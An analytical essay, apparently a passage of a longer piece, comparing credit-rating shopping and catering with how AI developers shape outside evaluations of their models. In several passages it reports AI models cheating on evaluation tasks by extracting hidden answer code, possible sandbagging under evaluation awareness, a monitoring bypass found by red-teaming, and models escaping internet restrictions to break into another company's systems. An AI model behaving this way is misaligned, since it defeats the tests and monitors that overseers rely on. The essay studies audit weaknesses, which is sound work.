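# How AI developers and AI models shape their own audits, and what credit ratings teach about it

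## How credit ratings and AI audits are made, and where the rated party has a hand in them

A credit rating is an opinion, given on a letter scale, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch issue these ratings, and investors who cannot examine the borrower themselves rely on them. Outside assessments of AI serve a similar purpose. An independent organisation tests a model, or inspects the company that built it, and reports what it found to people who have access to neither. In both fields, the company being assessed usually invites the assessor in, supplies much of the evidence and has some say over what the public sees. Economists and public investigators have studied for years how this affected credit ratings, most intensively after the financial crisis of 2007–09. The evidence on AI is much newer and more limited, and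 it is unclear how far the findings on credit ratings apply to AI.

Independence III was a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), a pool of debts sold to investors in slices of differing risk. Its sellers could issue the notes only if S&P rated the safest slice AAA and Moody's rated it Aaa, the top rating on each scale. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, quote that condition from the offering memorandum and report that CDO prospectuses typically contain one like it.

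In the AI case, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI had supplied the model and some non-public information about it. METR (2026) concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. In a notice at the top, METR stated that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text.

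The bank needed its grade to make a sale, while OpenAI's need for outside assessment was less pressing. OpenAI says outside assessors protect against "self-confirmation" and help it decide whether to deploy a model. In its framework, it promises outside evaluation only "when available and feasible", a phrase quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

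### What a rating measures, and who pays for it

S&P and Fitch grade a debt by its probability of default, while Moody's grades it by the loss an investor should expect. The scale runs from AAA down through AA, A and BBB to the speculative grades. Each small step on it, such as from A to A-minus, is called a notch. Debts rated BBB-minus or better count as investment grade.

The safety of a tranche, or slice, of a CDO depends on its place in the order of payment. Income from the pool of debts goes to the senior tranche first, while losses fall first on the "equity" tranche at the bottom and then move up. If a $100 million pool has a $10 million equity tranche and a $20 million middle tranche, the holders of the top $70 million lose nothing until the pool has lost more than $30 million. A pool of mediocre debts can therefore back a large amount of very safe notes, provided that somebody has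 correctly judged how bad the losses could get.

That judgement is the analyst's task. Griffin and Tang, drawing on the agencies' documents and on conversations with insiders, describe a method that starts from two assumptions: how much lenders recover after a default, and how strongly the defaults go together. The analyst then simulates the pool to get a distribution of losses. Each grade tolerates some probability of failure, D, and the analyst looks for the loss level (the "scenario default rate", or SDR) at which

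Pr(pool loss rate ≥ SDR) = D.

For AAA, D is extremely small. If the loss in the AAA scenario is 30 percent, roughly the top 70 percent of the notes can carry the grade. If the analyst then assumes that the debts are less likely to default together, extreme losses become rarer in the simulation, the loss in the AAA scenario drops to perhaps 20 percent, and 80 percent of the notes qualify. These figures are invented, but they show why a bank would care about an assumption in the model. With the second assumption, the same debts yield $10 million more of AAA notes on every $100 million.

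Investors accept lower interest on highly rated notes, and regulation adds to the value of a high rating. Some institutions are allowed to buy only investment-grade debt, and capital rules have let banks and insurers hold less capital against highly rated assets. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) point out in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* that an inflated rating gives investors bound by such rules more assets to choose from, so they may have reasons not to object to it. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered US federal agencies to remove references to ratings from most of their rules. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2017) note in *The Economics of Credit Rating Agencies* that this order did not apply to state and local governments or foreign regulators.

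Agencies once sold their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they switched to charging the issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt, under an arrangement called issuer-pays. The usual explanation, which Skreta and Veldkamp repeat, is that photocopiers let subscribers easily copy ratings and pass them on, so too few investors had a reason to pay. Sangiorgi and Spatt treat this as one case of a general problem with selling information, which the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they do not need to pay for it. Issuer-pays avoids this problem and makes ratings available to everyone, which Sangiorgi and Spatt count as a real advantage over the older system. It also makes the agency's customer the party that wants a high grade. However, issuer-pays had been in place for some thirty years before inflated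 ratings became a prominent worry, so Skreta and Veldkamp infer that something besides the payment arrangement must have changed. They suggest the growing share of complex securities, on which honest analysts can disagree.

### From term sheet to AAA

An underwriter is the bank that designs and sells the CDO on the issuer's behalf. While its sales staff visit prospective investors, its structuring team sends one or more rating agencies a term sheet, which summarizes the proposed deal. In Griffin and Tang's account, a business manager at the agency receives the term sheet and forwards it to an analytical manager for a preliminary evaluation. The agency's business and analytical sides then decide whether to take the job, so commercial staff have a say before anyone has studied the deal closely.

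If the agency accepts, the underwriter sends fuller information to a rating committee. The pool is often incomplete at this stage, so the analyst has to work from the projected characteristics of debts not yet bought. The agency and the underwriter may then debate the assumptions in the valuation. If they cannot agree, the underwriter can pay a small fee to break the contract and try another agency. It can also change the deal, for example by shrinking the AAA tranche, until it can get the required grades.

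The agencies gave CDO structurers free access to their rating software, so a structurer often knew what rating the model would probably give before asking for one. An issuer that can see the method can avoid a hopeless application and notice when an agency departs from its own rules. But a bank with the software can also try one pool after another until it finds the cheapest that still passes. The model did not fully determine the outcome, since Griffin and Tang found that AAA tranches were on average 12.1 percent larger than one agency's model implied.

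A preliminary grade, which Skreta and Veldkamp call a "shadow rating", is known only to the agency and the issuer unless the issuer pays to make it official. An investor who sees a AAA from one agency cannot tell whether another agency privately offered a lower grade.

Once the committee is ready, the agency can publish a pre-sale report for investors, but many CDOs have none. At closing, the underwriter prices and allocates the notes, and the CDO's manager uses the proceeds to complete the pool. After closing, a surveillance analyst at the agency monitors the CDO using data from its trustee and manager, and changes the rating if necessary.

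### From invitation to published AI report

In AI, "audit" covers different kinds of work. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do. METR's best-known measure, the "time horizon", is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or a safeguard fail. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, one of the flaws was that changing a single software setting made an agent's traffic bypass the monitoring entirely.

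Strictly speaking, an audit examines an organisation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines a company's activities, records, technologies and claims to establish whether the claims are accurate or the company meets a standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that full audits of leading AI developers, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) has since moved some way towards such audits by assessing the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which is a question about companies more than about any one model.

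Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes instead between generating facts and analysing evidence that others generated. Buck finds it "pretty weird" that writers on AI auditing conflate the two, since they require different skills, and suspects that outsiders will generate only a small part of the facts that matter when risks are serious. If that is right, even a very good auditor will reason mostly from what the developer has reported.

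An AI audit normally begins with the developer deciding whether to ask for one and whom to ask. Brundage and colleagues describe participation as voluntary and concentrated among a few developers, although rules in the European Union and Illinois have begun to call for outside evaluators or auditors. They estimate that perhaps a few hundred people specialise in this work. Evaluators also tend to specialise in particular risks. Apollo Research concentrates on deception by models, for example, and SecureBio on biological risks. The developer's choice of evaluator therefore largely determines what the audit examines.

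The developer and the evaluator then agree on a contract, which they almost always negotiate privately and keep confidential. Payment matters less here than in credit ratings, since philanthropists fund much of the field and developers pay for part of it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, though companies have provided access and tokens (the units they use to measure model usage). Access is scarcer than money, and an evaluator who wants to see the next model before its release has to stay on workable terms with the company that owns it. Brundage and colleagues worry that this puts implicit pressure on assessors to avoid damaging findings.

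The developer then decides what the evaluator will see. Most evaluators get "black-box" access, which lets them send inputs to a model and read its outputs. METR had broader access for GPT-5.6 Sol: the final version, a "railfree" variant, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Evaluators cannot always be sure which model they are testing. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that professional testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could not readily tell whether they were getting the strong model or a lesser one under the same name.

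Outside evaluators also have limited time. The UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to evaluate Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and METR had about three weeks to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Both periods are shorter than the minimum of 20 business days considered appropriate for most such evaluations under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* by miclchen, who compiled them from public documents with an AI model's help and spot-checked them. The list omits the many evaluations whose length nobody disclosed, so it cannot show what is typical.

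Auditors who get only a short time with a model may not reach a verdict. Apollo Research received its first version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January, twelve days before the launch, and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it wanted would have taken too long to develop.

During the tests, the evaluator makes judgements that can matter as much as a rating analyst's choice of correlation. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. When METR counted cheating attempts as failures, as it normally does, it estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. The estimate rose to 71 hours when METR discarded those attempts, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and to more than 270 hours when it counted them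 as successes. METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it.

Developers also have some influence over method. OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its "harness", the software through which a model uses tools, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends how outsiders should design their tests. Some of this helps evaluators, who will underrate a model if they set it up badly. Access to the test questions is a closer parallel to the banks' free software. Brundage and colleagues report that companies often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. A developer that trained on this data could raise a later score without changing much else about the model.

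Drafting and review come last, and one case is documented by date. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the exchange that followed. Anthropic shared non-public material on 6 March. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two finished versions on 27 April. One version reviewed the report as it stood, and the other allowed for corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make.

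The main correction concerned a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic had written that none of them believed the model met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but one had never directly answered the question. METR's revised review, which accounts for the correction, drops this criticism. Anthropic's correction resembles a bank reworking a CDO until it passes, and in this case the reworking made the report more accurate. METR also published its original review, which it recommends to readers. In it, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish it.

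Anthropic could have blocked publication of any of this. It had the right to redact sensitive information and, because the process was a pilot, a general veto over publication. It made no redactions. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR says that it did not change its conclusions or tone after OpenAI's review, and that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material. It still warned the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". That warning seems right for both cases, because the contracts allowed the developers to suppress findings, even though there is no sign that either did.

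### Where the rated party can act

Four terms describe how these procedures leave room for the rated party to influence the result. Scope is the set of systems, risks, periods and records that an assessment covers, and the access the assessor has to them. Selection is the rated party's power to choose and replace its assessor. Shopping means obtaining several verdicts and publishing only the favourable ones. Catering means that an assessor softens its own standard to win or keep a client.

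| Stage | CDO rating | AI assessment | Opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the assessor | Underwriter approaches one or more agencies | Developer invites an evaluator, or nobody | Selection |
| Agreeing terms | Small fee if the underwriter breaks off | Private contract on access, secrecy and publication | Selection, scope |
| Supplying evidence | Underwriter describes a pool that is often incomplete | Developer chooses model version, documents and time allowed | Scope |
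| Anticipating the result | Free use of the agency's software | Developer's own tests, sometimes sight of the evaluator's questions | Shopping |
| Reaching a judgement | Talks over assumptions | Scoring choices, comments on drafts | Catering |
| Publishing | Issuer pays to make a shadow rating official | Developer may redact or, under some contracts, veto | Shopping |
| Afterwards | Agency monitors the CDO and hopes for the next one | Usually no follow-up; evaluator hopes to see the next model | Selection, catering |

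Shopping and catering can both inflate ratings, but they need different remedies. Sangiorgi and Spatt stress that shopping biases the ratings investors see even when every agency is honest, because the low ones never appear. Forcing issuers to disclose every preliminary rating would remove that bias, but it would not correct the ratings of an agency that had already softened its standard.

Shopping may also be harder to spot in AI. Readers can compare the letter grades two agencies give the same tranche, but AI evaluators use different tests and scoring rules, so a missing verdict isn't obvious. Timing can have a similar effect. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers who commission reviews case by case may do so when they expect a good result.

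One possible check on the rated party's influence is an assessment it did not request. Rating agencies sometimes issue unsolicited ratings, which tend to be lower than the ones issuers buy. Sangiorgi and Spatt give two explanations that are hard to separate: issuers buy ratings when they expect good ones, and agencies may punish issuers who do not buy. Regulators once discouraged unsolicited ratings as a form of extortion but later favoured them as a benchmark. METR labels some of its AI evaluations, including those of the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, as done without company involvement. An evaluator in this position can use only what the developer has released, so it learns little about unreleased models or internal practices.

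### Two differences

Defaults eventually expose a bad credit rating. CDOs began to take large losses in mid-2007, the agencies downgraded many formerly AAA tranches in 2008 and 2009, and researchers could then compare the ratings with the actual losses. Even this feedback was slow and noisy. Skreta and Veldkamp, writing in 2009, thought that proof of bias in the newest securities was a long way off, because the record was short and a run of bad luck could look much like bias.

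Assessors get even less feedback on many of the AI risks they care most about. Buck expects current risks to be inconsequential "up until shortly before they're severe". If so, careless and careful assessments could both look sound for years. An incident can provide some feedback, as when OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access during internal testing in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research went on site to investigate. But an incident like that tests one set of safeguards on one occasion, whereas analysts can check a rating scale against thousands of defaults.

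The other difference is that an AI model may itself react to being assessed, while a bond cannot. A bond's issuer can react, and Sangiorgi and Spatt discuss how a rating changes a firm's borrowing costs and, through them, its investments. A model may be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and may act differently as a result. For instance, it might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the share of cases where the model remarked on being evaluated rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent during one phase of training.

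METR saw substantial reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol too. It found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it, and said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less. Those models might be safer, or they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell which is true from a conventional pre-deployment evaluation, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

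## Economic and statistical models of biased assessment

Agencies that err independently should rate some debts too high and others too low, so independent, honest mistakes alone would not explain ratings that are mostly too high. *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) considers three explanations for what went wrong before 2008. The agencies may all have made the same mistake, such as underestimating how often mortgages default together. They may have catered to issuers, or issuers may have shopped for ratings. Economic models of catering and shopping show how much dishonesty or gullibility each one requires, and shopping requires surprisingly little of either.

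### Shopping among honest agencies

In the formal model behind that essay, Skreta and Veldkamp describe an issuer with a risky asset to sell. Two agencies can each produce a rating, which equals the asset's true payoff plus a random error. The errors average zero and have standard deviation σ, and neither agency ever shades its rating. The issuer pays a small fee to see a shadow rating and another to publish it, and it can look at one rating before deciding whether to ask for a second. Investors then bid for the asset, and the price comes out as

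price = (expected payoff − risk aversion × variance of payoff × quantity sold) / return on a safe asset.

Under this formula, publishing a second rating makes investors less uncertain, and they pay more for a less risky asset. But if the second rating is low, publishing it also lowers the payoff they expect, which gives the issuer a reason to withhold it.

Suppose the parameters take the values in the paper's own example, where investors initially expect a payoff of 10 and publishing a rating costs 0.3, and suppose σ is 1. If the two ratings are 10.1 and 9.9, publishing the lower one alongside the higher adds about 0.42 to the issuer's revenue, so the issuer publishes both. If they are 10.5 and 9.5, publishing the lower one adds only about 0.10, so the issuer hides it.

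Skreta and Veldkamp define a more complex asset as one with a larger σ. When σ is small, agencies nearly agree, and hiding a rating gains the issuer almost nothing. As σ grows, ratings differ enough for issuers to benefit from shopping, and the published ratings become biased even though each agency's full set of ratings is still accurate on average. This is why they attribute the problem to the growth of complex securities. Issuers sold under $10 billion of structured-finance CDOs in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006.

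The summary above simplifies the model's threshold. The issuer of a very simple asset also publishes only one rating, because a second would give investors too little information to justify the fee, but this causes little bias because the two ratings would be almost identical. When an asset is extremely complex, ratings are so noisy that investors mostly ignore them and issuers stop buying them. Bias therefore rises with complexity and then falls sharply. Between these extremes, an issuer may prefer a more complex asset because widely scattered ratings give it more to choose from. If the law required it to publish every rating it obtained, it would prefer a simple asset.

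Suppose an issuer always publishes the highest of n ratings, and the rating errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. On average, the published rating exceeds the truth by 0.56σ when n is 2, by 0.85σ when n is 3 and by 1.16σ when n is 5. The figure for two ratings follows because the higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased and the expected gap is 2σ/√π, so the expected excess is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. If σ is one notch, an issuer who consults five honest agencies can expect a published rating more than one notch too high.

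More competition among agencies increases this bias, or at best leaves it unchanged. A new agency gives issuers another rating to choose from, and if competition also lowers the price of shadow ratings, issuers may request more of them. Skreta and Veldkamp add that an issuer may not approach the new agency, which would leave the bias unchanged. The bias is smaller when agencies make similar mistakes. The expected excess from choosing the higher of two ratings is 0.56σ if their errors are uncorrelated, but 0.40σ if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Issuers therefore gain less from shopping among agencies with similar methods, although a second opinion from such an agency is also less informative.

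Letting investors buy the ratings would remove issuers' motive to shop for favorable ones, because an investor who has seen several ratings will use all of them when deciding what to bid. But there may then be too little demand for any ratings to be produced. If producing a rating costs c per investor and a fraction λ of investors buy it, each buyer pays c/λ. An investor who expects nobody else to buy would bear the whole cost, while one who expects many others to buy can learn part of what they know from the price they bid, without buying a rating. Skreta and Veldkamp find that the market can reach an equilibrium where nobody buys, and they think biased ratings could be better than none.

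Skreta and Veldkamp's model depends heavily on the assumption that investors take every published rating at face value and never ask whether the issuer has hidden another. They defend this as reasonable for a limited time, because investors who had seen only simple assets would have had no reason to suspect bias and would have needed a lot of data to notice that things had changed. The assumption is much less plausible once a scandal has made the practice famous. If investors mentally discount ratings, they write, "then this problem has corrected itself."

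### What buyers can infer from a missing rating

According to a standard argument, buyers who think carefully can defeat selective publication completely. Suppose everyone knows that a seller has a whole-number rating from 1 to 10, with each value equally likely, and that publishing it is free. If buyers treat an unpublished rating as average, at 5.5, every seller with a 6 or better will publish. Buyers then realise that an unpublished rating must be from 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 publish too. The average unpublished rating is now 2, so the seller with a 3 publishes, followed by the seller with a 2. This process, which economists call unravelling, ends with buyers treating an unpublished rating as a 1, and only the worst seller has nothing to gain by publishing.

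The argument holds only if buyers reason this way and know that the rating exists. Publication must also be free or nearly free, since otherwise a seller may stay silent only to save the fee. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, concentrate on whether buyers know that the rating exists. In their model, investors are fully rational, agencies are honest and the issuer starts out knowing no more about its project than anyone else. Ratings are either high or low. When investors can see which agencies the issuer has approached, unravelling works. The issuer buys one rating, publishes it if it is high and abandons the project if it is low.

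When contacts are hidden, an issuer with one high rating is tempted to buy another in secret. If the second is also high, the issuer publishes both and gets a better price. If it is low, the issuer throws it away and investors see one high rating, as they would have anyway. They know that some issuers do this, but they cannot tell which, so they mark down every lone high rating:

price = value at face value − q × (value at face value − value with a hidden low rating),

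where q is the probability that the issuer is hiding a low rating.

The paper's illustrative parameter values show how large the discount can be. A project costs 1 to fund and pays 2 if it succeeds. Good projects always succeed, bad ones always fail, and 40 percent are good. Each rating is right 90 percent of the time. Taken at face value, one high rating makes the project worth about 1.71. In the equilibrium that Sangiorgi and Spatt plot, an issuer with one high rating secretly seeks a second 68 percent of the time. When investors see only one high rating, the issuer is therefore hiding a low one about 31 percent of the time, and the price drops to about 1.43. A project with only one published high rating fails about 29 percent of the time, double the 14 percent it would be if nobody shopped for ratings.

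Investors lose nothing on average at that price, but shopping still does harm. An issuer that hides a low rating sells a project for 1.43 when it is worth 0.80 and cost 1 to fund, so money goes into projects that should never have started. An issuer that asked for only one rating gets 1.43 for a project worth 1.71, because it cannot prove that it didn't shop. Investors also get less accurate information than the agencies produced.

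The agencies have little reason to end the secrecy. In an extension of the model, each agency chooses whether to tell investors that an issuer has bought its rating. Sangiorgi and Spatt find that full openness does not last when ratings are cheap to produce, because an agency can charge more for a rating that the issuer is free to withhold. They recommend requiring disclosure that an issuer has received a preliminary rating, which in their model has the same effect as disclosing the rating. Skreta and Veldkamp are less hopeful about compulsory disclosure, because there is no clear line between informal advice and a rating, and an issuer can alter its security slightly so that an unwelcome rating no longer applies.

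The right picture of investors may vary between markets. For corporate bonds, *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (2019) offers evidence that investors demand higher yields where shopping has biased the ratings. This evidence fits Sangiorgi and Spatt's model better.

AI assessment looks more like their hidden case, because its contracts are confidential. If each evaluation were announced when it began, readers could draw conclusions when no report followed. Those conclusions would still be weaker than in the simple argument, because a developer may have a good security reason for withholding a report.

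### Catering and reputation

In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) drop the assumption that agencies are honest. In their model, an investment is good or bad with equal probability. The agency sets its fee, receives a private signal about the investment and proposes a rating, and the issuer pays only if it decides to publish the rating. Since no issuer will pay for a bad rating, an agency that sees a bad signal earns its fee only if it lies.

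What holds it back is the risk of getting caught. If the agency has called an investment good against its own signal, and the investment defaults, investors discover the lie and ignore the agency from then on. Let F be the fee, e the probability that the signal is correct, d the probability that a bad investment defaults and R the value of the agency's future business. The agency inflates the rating when

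F > e × d × R.

If the signal is right 90 percent of the time and half of all bad investments default, the agency lies when the fee exceeds 45 percent of the value of its future business. If only a tenth of bad investments default, as might happen in a boom, that threshold falls to 9 percent, only because the agency is less likely to be found out.

The money for the inflated fee comes from investors who take ratings at face value, whom Bolton and colleagues call "trusting". Other investors understand the agency's incentives and refuse to buy at the inflated price. The more trusting investors there are, the more the issuer can earn from a false rating and the more it will pay for one. Bolton and colleagues suggest that investors may be trusting because they have little reason to investigate, like a pension fund manager whose pay hardly depends on returns.

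Bolton and colleagues also find that, even if all agencies tell the truth, one agency serves the market better than two, provided there are enough trusting investors. With two agencies, an issuer who receives one good and one bad rating can hide the bad one and charge trusting investors a price that other investors won't pay. But two truthful agencies are still better than one that lies, so the result doesn't support monopoly in general. Requiring every issuer to buy and publish both ratings would work better than either arrangement, because an agency would then get paid no matter what rating it gave.

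Bolton and colleagues treat the value of reputation as given for most of the paper, but in a two-period version they derive it from the profits the agency stands to lose. The agency always lies in the second period because it has no future profits to protect. It tells the truth in the first period only if it weights future profits more than 1/(e × d) times as heavily as present ones, which is about 2.2 times with the figures above. That condition is likely to fail towards the end of a boom.

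Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, examine the agencies' defence that the risk to their reputation kept them from being lax. They model a single agency whose reputation changes over time. In Bolton and colleagues' summary of the results, the agency may go through cycles, rating accurately until investors trust it and then using that trust to sell inflated ratings. Its incentive to be honest also weakens as complex products make up more of its business. A good record is therefore poor evidence of how an agency will behave when the type or volume of its work changes. Mathis and colleagues propose a "platform-pays" model as a remedy. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, let the value of reputation depend on economic conditions, including fee income, default rates and competition for analysts.

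Cole and Cooley call much of the regulatory concern with the issuer-pays model "a distraction". Skreta and Veldkamp's results lend this view some support, since ratings shopping biases published ratings even when payment has no effect on what any agency concludes.

In Bolton and colleagues' model, agencies would have no reason to lie if they were paid in advance, whatever they report. Issuers could still hide bad ratings, and Sangiorgi and Spatt find that upfront fees reduce ratings shopping without ending it. Upfront payment might also make agencies careless, because an agency that gets the same fee for careful and careless work has no financial reason to be careful when nobody can observe the difference. Bolton and colleagues therefore combine upfront payment with automatic publication and outside oversight of the agencies' methods.

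The inequality can be applied to AI, with some caution. For an evaluator that takes no money from developers, F can stand for the value of access to the next model. The term d is worrying because, if serious flaws in AI models usually cause no visible harm until late, a lenient evaluator runs little risk of exposure, and even a small favour could outweigh that risk. The economic model leaves out evaluators who care about the truth for its own sake, an omission that probably matters more in a field of non-profits than it did on Wall Street.

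### Choosing what gets tested

A developer can also influence an assessment through its scope. Suppose an AI model has ten areas of risk, two of which contain a serious flaw. An evaluator has time to test four areas, and a test always finds the flaw if there is one. If the evaluator picks the four at random, the probability of missing both flaws is

C(8,4) / C(10,4) = 70/210 = 1/3,

where C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

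If the developer picks the areas and knows where the flaws are, it can offer four of the eight sound areas, and the audit is then certain to miss the flaws. A right to exclude just two areas, perhaps on grounds of confidentiality, achieves the same result. A right to exclude only one still lets the developer raise the chance of a clean report from 1/3 to 5/9.

Extra testing helps only if the developer does not steer it. If a model has flaws in two of ten areas, testing eight areas at random would miss both flaws 1 time in 45, while a developer who knew where the flaws were could choose eight areas that miss them every time. A reader who initially thinks the model is equally likely to have two flaws or none should lower the probability of flaws from 1/2 to 1/4 after a clean report on four random areas, but should leave it at 1/2 if the developer chose the four areas to avoid any flaws.

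None of the remedies for shopping and catering would catch this, because the developer hasn't hidden a second report, the evaluator has kept to its standard, and every sentence the evaluator published may be true. But excluding the developer from decisions about scope also has a drawback. A candid developer could point the evaluator straight to both flaws, whereas a random choice of four areas finds both only 2 times in 15. A developer that doesn't know where the flaws are can't deliberately avoid them, though it may steer evaluators towards the areas it has worked on hardest.

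### Auditors that share a model with the system they audit

An auditor that can freely choose what to examine may still miss a flaw because its tools fail in the same places as the audited system. This is a particular concern when the auditor uses AI agents. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that auditors should grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three axes. The principal axis concerns who controls the auditor. The substrate axis concerns the technical components that the auditor's AI shares with the audited system, and the evidence axis concerns who could have altered the records.

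| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review themselves | Same model family, version and tools | The system's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs the provider controls |
| 2 | Separate organisation, paid by the audited party | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records that an outside party has witnessed |
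| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and checks that others can reproduce | Records produced in hardware that can prove which code ran |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. Even an auditor appointed by a regulator would get an overall grade of 0 if it relied on the audited system's own account. Some existing arrangements do not fit the scale neatly. For example, developers invite METR but do not pay it, which puts it somewhere between grades 2 and 3 on the principal axis.

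For the substrate axis, Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow from reliability engineering. Let pA be the probability that the audited system misses a fault, pB the probability that the auditor misses it, and ρ the correlation between the two misses. Then

Pr(both miss) = pA pB + ρ √(pA(1 − pA) pB(1 − pB)).

Suppose the system and the auditor each miss 10 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, 1 percent of faults get past both, so the auditor catches 90 percent of those the system missed. If the correlation is 0.5, the share that gets past both rises to 5.5 percent, and the auditor catches only 45 percent of those the system missed. At a correlation of 1, it catches none of them, even though it still catches 90 percent of all faults when measured alone.

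Adding more auditors of the same kind soon stops helping. If n auditors have the same correlation ρ with one another, their combined verdict is worth as much as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent auditors. At ρ = 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8 and a hundred are worth 1.98. No number of them is worth more than two. Different vendors may not be different enough, either: Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that carried about two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44.

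They also argue that auditors built on the same model will all miss some of the same faults, so a single auditor built on a different model could do better than any number of them. It is unclear how common these shared misses are. With a 10 percent miss rate and the correlation from the judging panel, they could make up anywhere from zero to 4.6 percent of all faults. Correlations between pairs of auditors cannot narrow this range, because the rival explanations predict different results only for three or more auditors.

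Ghanem and Al-Bander then calculate detection rates for whole audits. An internal team that relies on the provider's logs and uses an auditing agent from the same model family as the system finds and reports 5.9 percent of the missed faults it could in principle see. For an outside firm with a different model and tamper-evident records, the rate is at least 77.3 percent for every type of fault considered. These rates are calculated from parameters the authors assumed, not measured in actual audits. The 5.9 percent, for example, assumes that 90 percent of a same-family auditor's misses have a shared cause and that an internal team reports 60 percent of what it finds. It ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 percent when those two inputs vary over the ranges the authors consider plausible.

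The calculation also omits false alarms and anything the human auditors might find on their own. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose replacing the assumptions with data by planting known faults in test agents and counting how many get past auditors at each substrate grade.

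## What official inquiries found in the files of rating agencies and banks

After the crash, three US inquiries collected emails and testimony relevant to whether anyone at a rating agency or bank engaged in shopping or catering, which economic models alone cannot show. Most of the evidence concerns CDOs and residential mortgage-backed securities (RMBS), which are pools of home loans sold in tranches. The models can show only how shopping and catering would bias ratings.

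The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, conducted the first inquiry. Its staff used new legal powers to examine whether Fitch, Moody's and S&P followed their published methods and managed their conflicts of interest, according to beSpacific's *SEC Examinations Find Shortcomings in Credit Rating Agencies' Practices*. The staff published a summary in July 2008, and SEC Actions' *SEC Staff Report On Credit Rating Agencies* notes that it covered the period from January 2004. The law granting these powers barred the SEC from regulating the substance of rating methods, so the staff could fault an agency for breaking its own rules but could not make it adopt better ones.

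Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in May 2009 and gave it the power to subpoena documents and witnesses. The commission interviewed more than 700 people. Six of its ten members were Democrats and four were Republicans, according to House Oversight Committee Democrats (2011). The majority called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction" (quoted in Rusch, *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*). Four members dissented from the report.

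The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also had subpoena power, and its Democratic chairman and senior Republican jointly endorsed its findings. Bean recalls in *Investigating the Financial Crisis* (2016) that the whole inquiry took over two years and collected more than 50 million pages. For the part on ratings, the staff reviewed hundreds of thousands of documents from Moody's and S&P and conducted nearly two dozen interviews. The Subcommittee released 100 exhibits at a hearing in April 2010, including the memorandum and emails in its *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). It released its final report a year later.

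### Loan data the agencies did not have

To rate an RMBS, an analyst typically ran the issuer's loan data through the agency's model. The analyst did little further work on credit risk and concentrated on the deal's legal structure. The result therefore depended on the issuer's data and on the past loans used to build the model.

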